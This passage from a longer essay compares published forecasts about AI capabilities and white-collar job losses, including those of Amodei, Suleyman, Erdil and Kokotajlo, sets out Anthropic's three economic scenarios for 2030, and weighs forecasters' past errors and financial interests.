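Some forecasts about AI and work concern what AI will be able to do, and others concern how many people will have jobs. Amodei made his forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), and The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes what Suleyman told the Financial Times. Lichtenberg reports McCrory's forecast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded the views of Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress.

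| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Subject | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | Jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most computer-based professional tasks in 12 to 18 months | Tasks | February to August 2027 |
| McCrory, July 2026 | AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher a year from now | Jobs | July 2027 |
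| Patel, November 2026 | AI will match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030 | Ability | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027 | Ability | End of 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Median date for full automation is 2040 | Ability | 2040 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In this loop, the supply of chips stays fixed, but better models find ways to use the chips more efficiently and so produce still better models. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that this leads to AI better than any human expert within about three years. Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20% because he considers the evidence for such a loop too weak.

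The outcome by 2029 will be only weak evidence of who judged better. If we take Erdil's probability of an explosion by then as 20% and Kokotajlo's as 50%, and trust them equally at the start, the odds would favour Erdil's judgement by only 1.6 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.5) if there is no explosion, and Kokotajlo's by 2.5 to 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.2) if there is one.

Erdil also made predictions that we can check sooner. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If a system did well at games it had not trained on, that would be evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules by acting.

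Skilled workers could lose their jobs before 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation. Erdil gives even odds that full automation comes earlier, and a law firm can go from ten junior lawyers to six long before AI can do everything. But even if Patel's forecast comes true in 2030, most professionals could still have their jobs at the end of 2031.

### Forecasts of job losses

Amodei's forecast is hard to prove wrong, because he said "could" and gave no probability. The early end of his range has already passed, and American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, far below 10%. In ADP payroll records, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 11% in the three and a half years to that month. To reach half of its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by another 44% (1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.89) in less than four years, much faster than it has so far.

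Amodei's emphasis has also shifted, as Lichtenberg describes. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Both could be true at different stages, since the remaining 10% protects jobs only while AI can't do it and demand for the work grows enough to offset the higher productivity.

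A headline overstated Suleyman's forecast, and he later scaled it back. He had said that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks, and that "most of those tasks" would be fully automated. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, extended this to all white-collar work. In June, Suleyman said that AI would automate mundane tasks but not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*). Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, called him the latest of several AI leaders to walk back comments about job loss. By October he was citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI would affect only about 5% of jobs in this way within ten years (Sina, 2026, *10年内仅5%*).

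The original forecast could still be partly right in August 2027. By the time Suleyman spoke, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of GDPval's comparisons with professionals. But full automation means nobody has to check the result, and none of the six models Epoch AI tested in November met that standard.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic's research institute, set out three possible paths for the American economy. They stress that the scenarios are not predictions, so they give no probabilities. Their model divides workers into a cognitive group, which includes managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, and everyone else, and it assumes that AI affects only the cognitive group's tasks. Users choose how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity,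 how often it works alone, and how many new tasks it creates for people. They also choose how slowly wages adjust and how hard it is to change occupation.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Workers' share of income (now about 60%) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Effect on employment | Unemployment 0.1 points higher | Cognitive employment 4% lower | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

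AI could become able to do much of today's knowledge work without displacing many workers. In the substantial scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly without help, but firms still do most of these tasks without it. Of every 1,000 workers today, about 622 do cognitive work. By 2030 in this scenario, 25 of those 622 have lost that work to AI, and 18 of the 25 have found jobs in other occupations.

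In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, and the economy grows by 15% a year. Cognitive workers are about 62% of the workforce, so if nearly one in five of them is unemployed, those unemployed cognitive workers alone make up 11% or 12% of all workers. Anthropic's most disruptive scenario therefore only just reaches the 10–20% range that its chief executive mentioned in 2025.

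The model may understate the disruption, because it leaves out the fall in spending when many people lose their jobs. It also can't produce the runaway research progress that Patel expects, because physical work still limits research in the model. On the other hand, it assumes that demand for cognitive workers falls as AI spreads, and some of the economists who reviewed it doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario already understates what the data show. Almost all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027, so the calm labour market of mid-2026 is consistent with each of them.

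Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do and how firms would use it. The median answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, and about one respondent in ten held views that fit the extreme one. Most respondents have no special knowledge of AI, so the survey shows what the public expects rather than what is likely.

### Errors in both directions

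Sceptics have often underrated what models could soon do. Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve school competition problems. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Only two years earlier, Patel had asked Amodei why models that knew so much couldn't connect ideas from different fields to make a discovery. Windsor was similarly mistaken in being certain that GPT-5 would be unable to reason.

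Forecasters have responded by moving their dates earlier. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, Patel gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across the board, by 2040. He now expects more than that by 2030. If the title of Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reflects Erdil's view at the time, he expected it around 2055. His current median for "full automation", which may not mean quite the same thing, is about 15 years earlier. Both men have followed the same mathematical results, so their moves toward earlier dates don't independently confirm each other.

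Several people who build AI have made the opposite mistake about jobs. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the best known. In 2025 Axios reported that many executives expected machines to replace workers gradually and then suddenly, perhaps in 2026. Employers have since cut some entry-level hiring, but they have not suddenly replaced professionals. Forecasts about earlier changes did no better. Anthropic cites a prominent study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but ten years later employment in most of them was still growing healthily.

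Both kinds of error can occur at once because firms take much longer to reorganise than developers take to release a new ability. People who predict job losses directly from test scores will tend to expect them too soon, while those who take steady employment as proof that models can't do the work will underrate the models. But the famous forecasts are a biased sample, since people remember bold predictions that failed and forget cautious ones.

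Most forecasters also have something to gain. Amodei and Suleyman sell AI, and when they warn that it will replace lawyers, they also advertise what it can do. Microsoft sells Copilot to office workers and has reasons to reassure them too, so Suleyman's retreat isn't clearly against the company's interest. Amodei did propose a tax on AI companies' revenue, which he said would cost him money. Patel's podcast has sponsors that sell services to software developers and AI companies. Erdil works for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if investors expected faster progress than he does, so his caution is somewhat more credible.

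Sceptics have interests as well. Windsor's research firm sells analysis, a kind of skilled work he considers safe. In The Straits Times' *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor calls Suleyman's forecast "profoundly incorrect" and says that such predictions underrate what other people's jobs involve. Michael Davis, a legal researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), argues that the tasks Suleyman has in mind are mostly routine, such as filling in spreadsheets and looking things up. He admits that Suleyman's list probably includes academics and journalists too. Davis may be right about the tasks, but many people are paid to do them.

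The record of forecasts about ability matters more for premise 3 than the record of forecasts about jobs. Developers have repeatedly built abilities sooner than sceptics expected when a program could check the answers, and simulations can now check answers to many causal questions. Premise 3 is therefore probably false for problems whose causal system someone has already described. The record is a much poorer guide to how soon a model will learn what a particular audience enjoys, or learn to ask when the nurses recorded severity, because developers still have no easy way to score those abilities.
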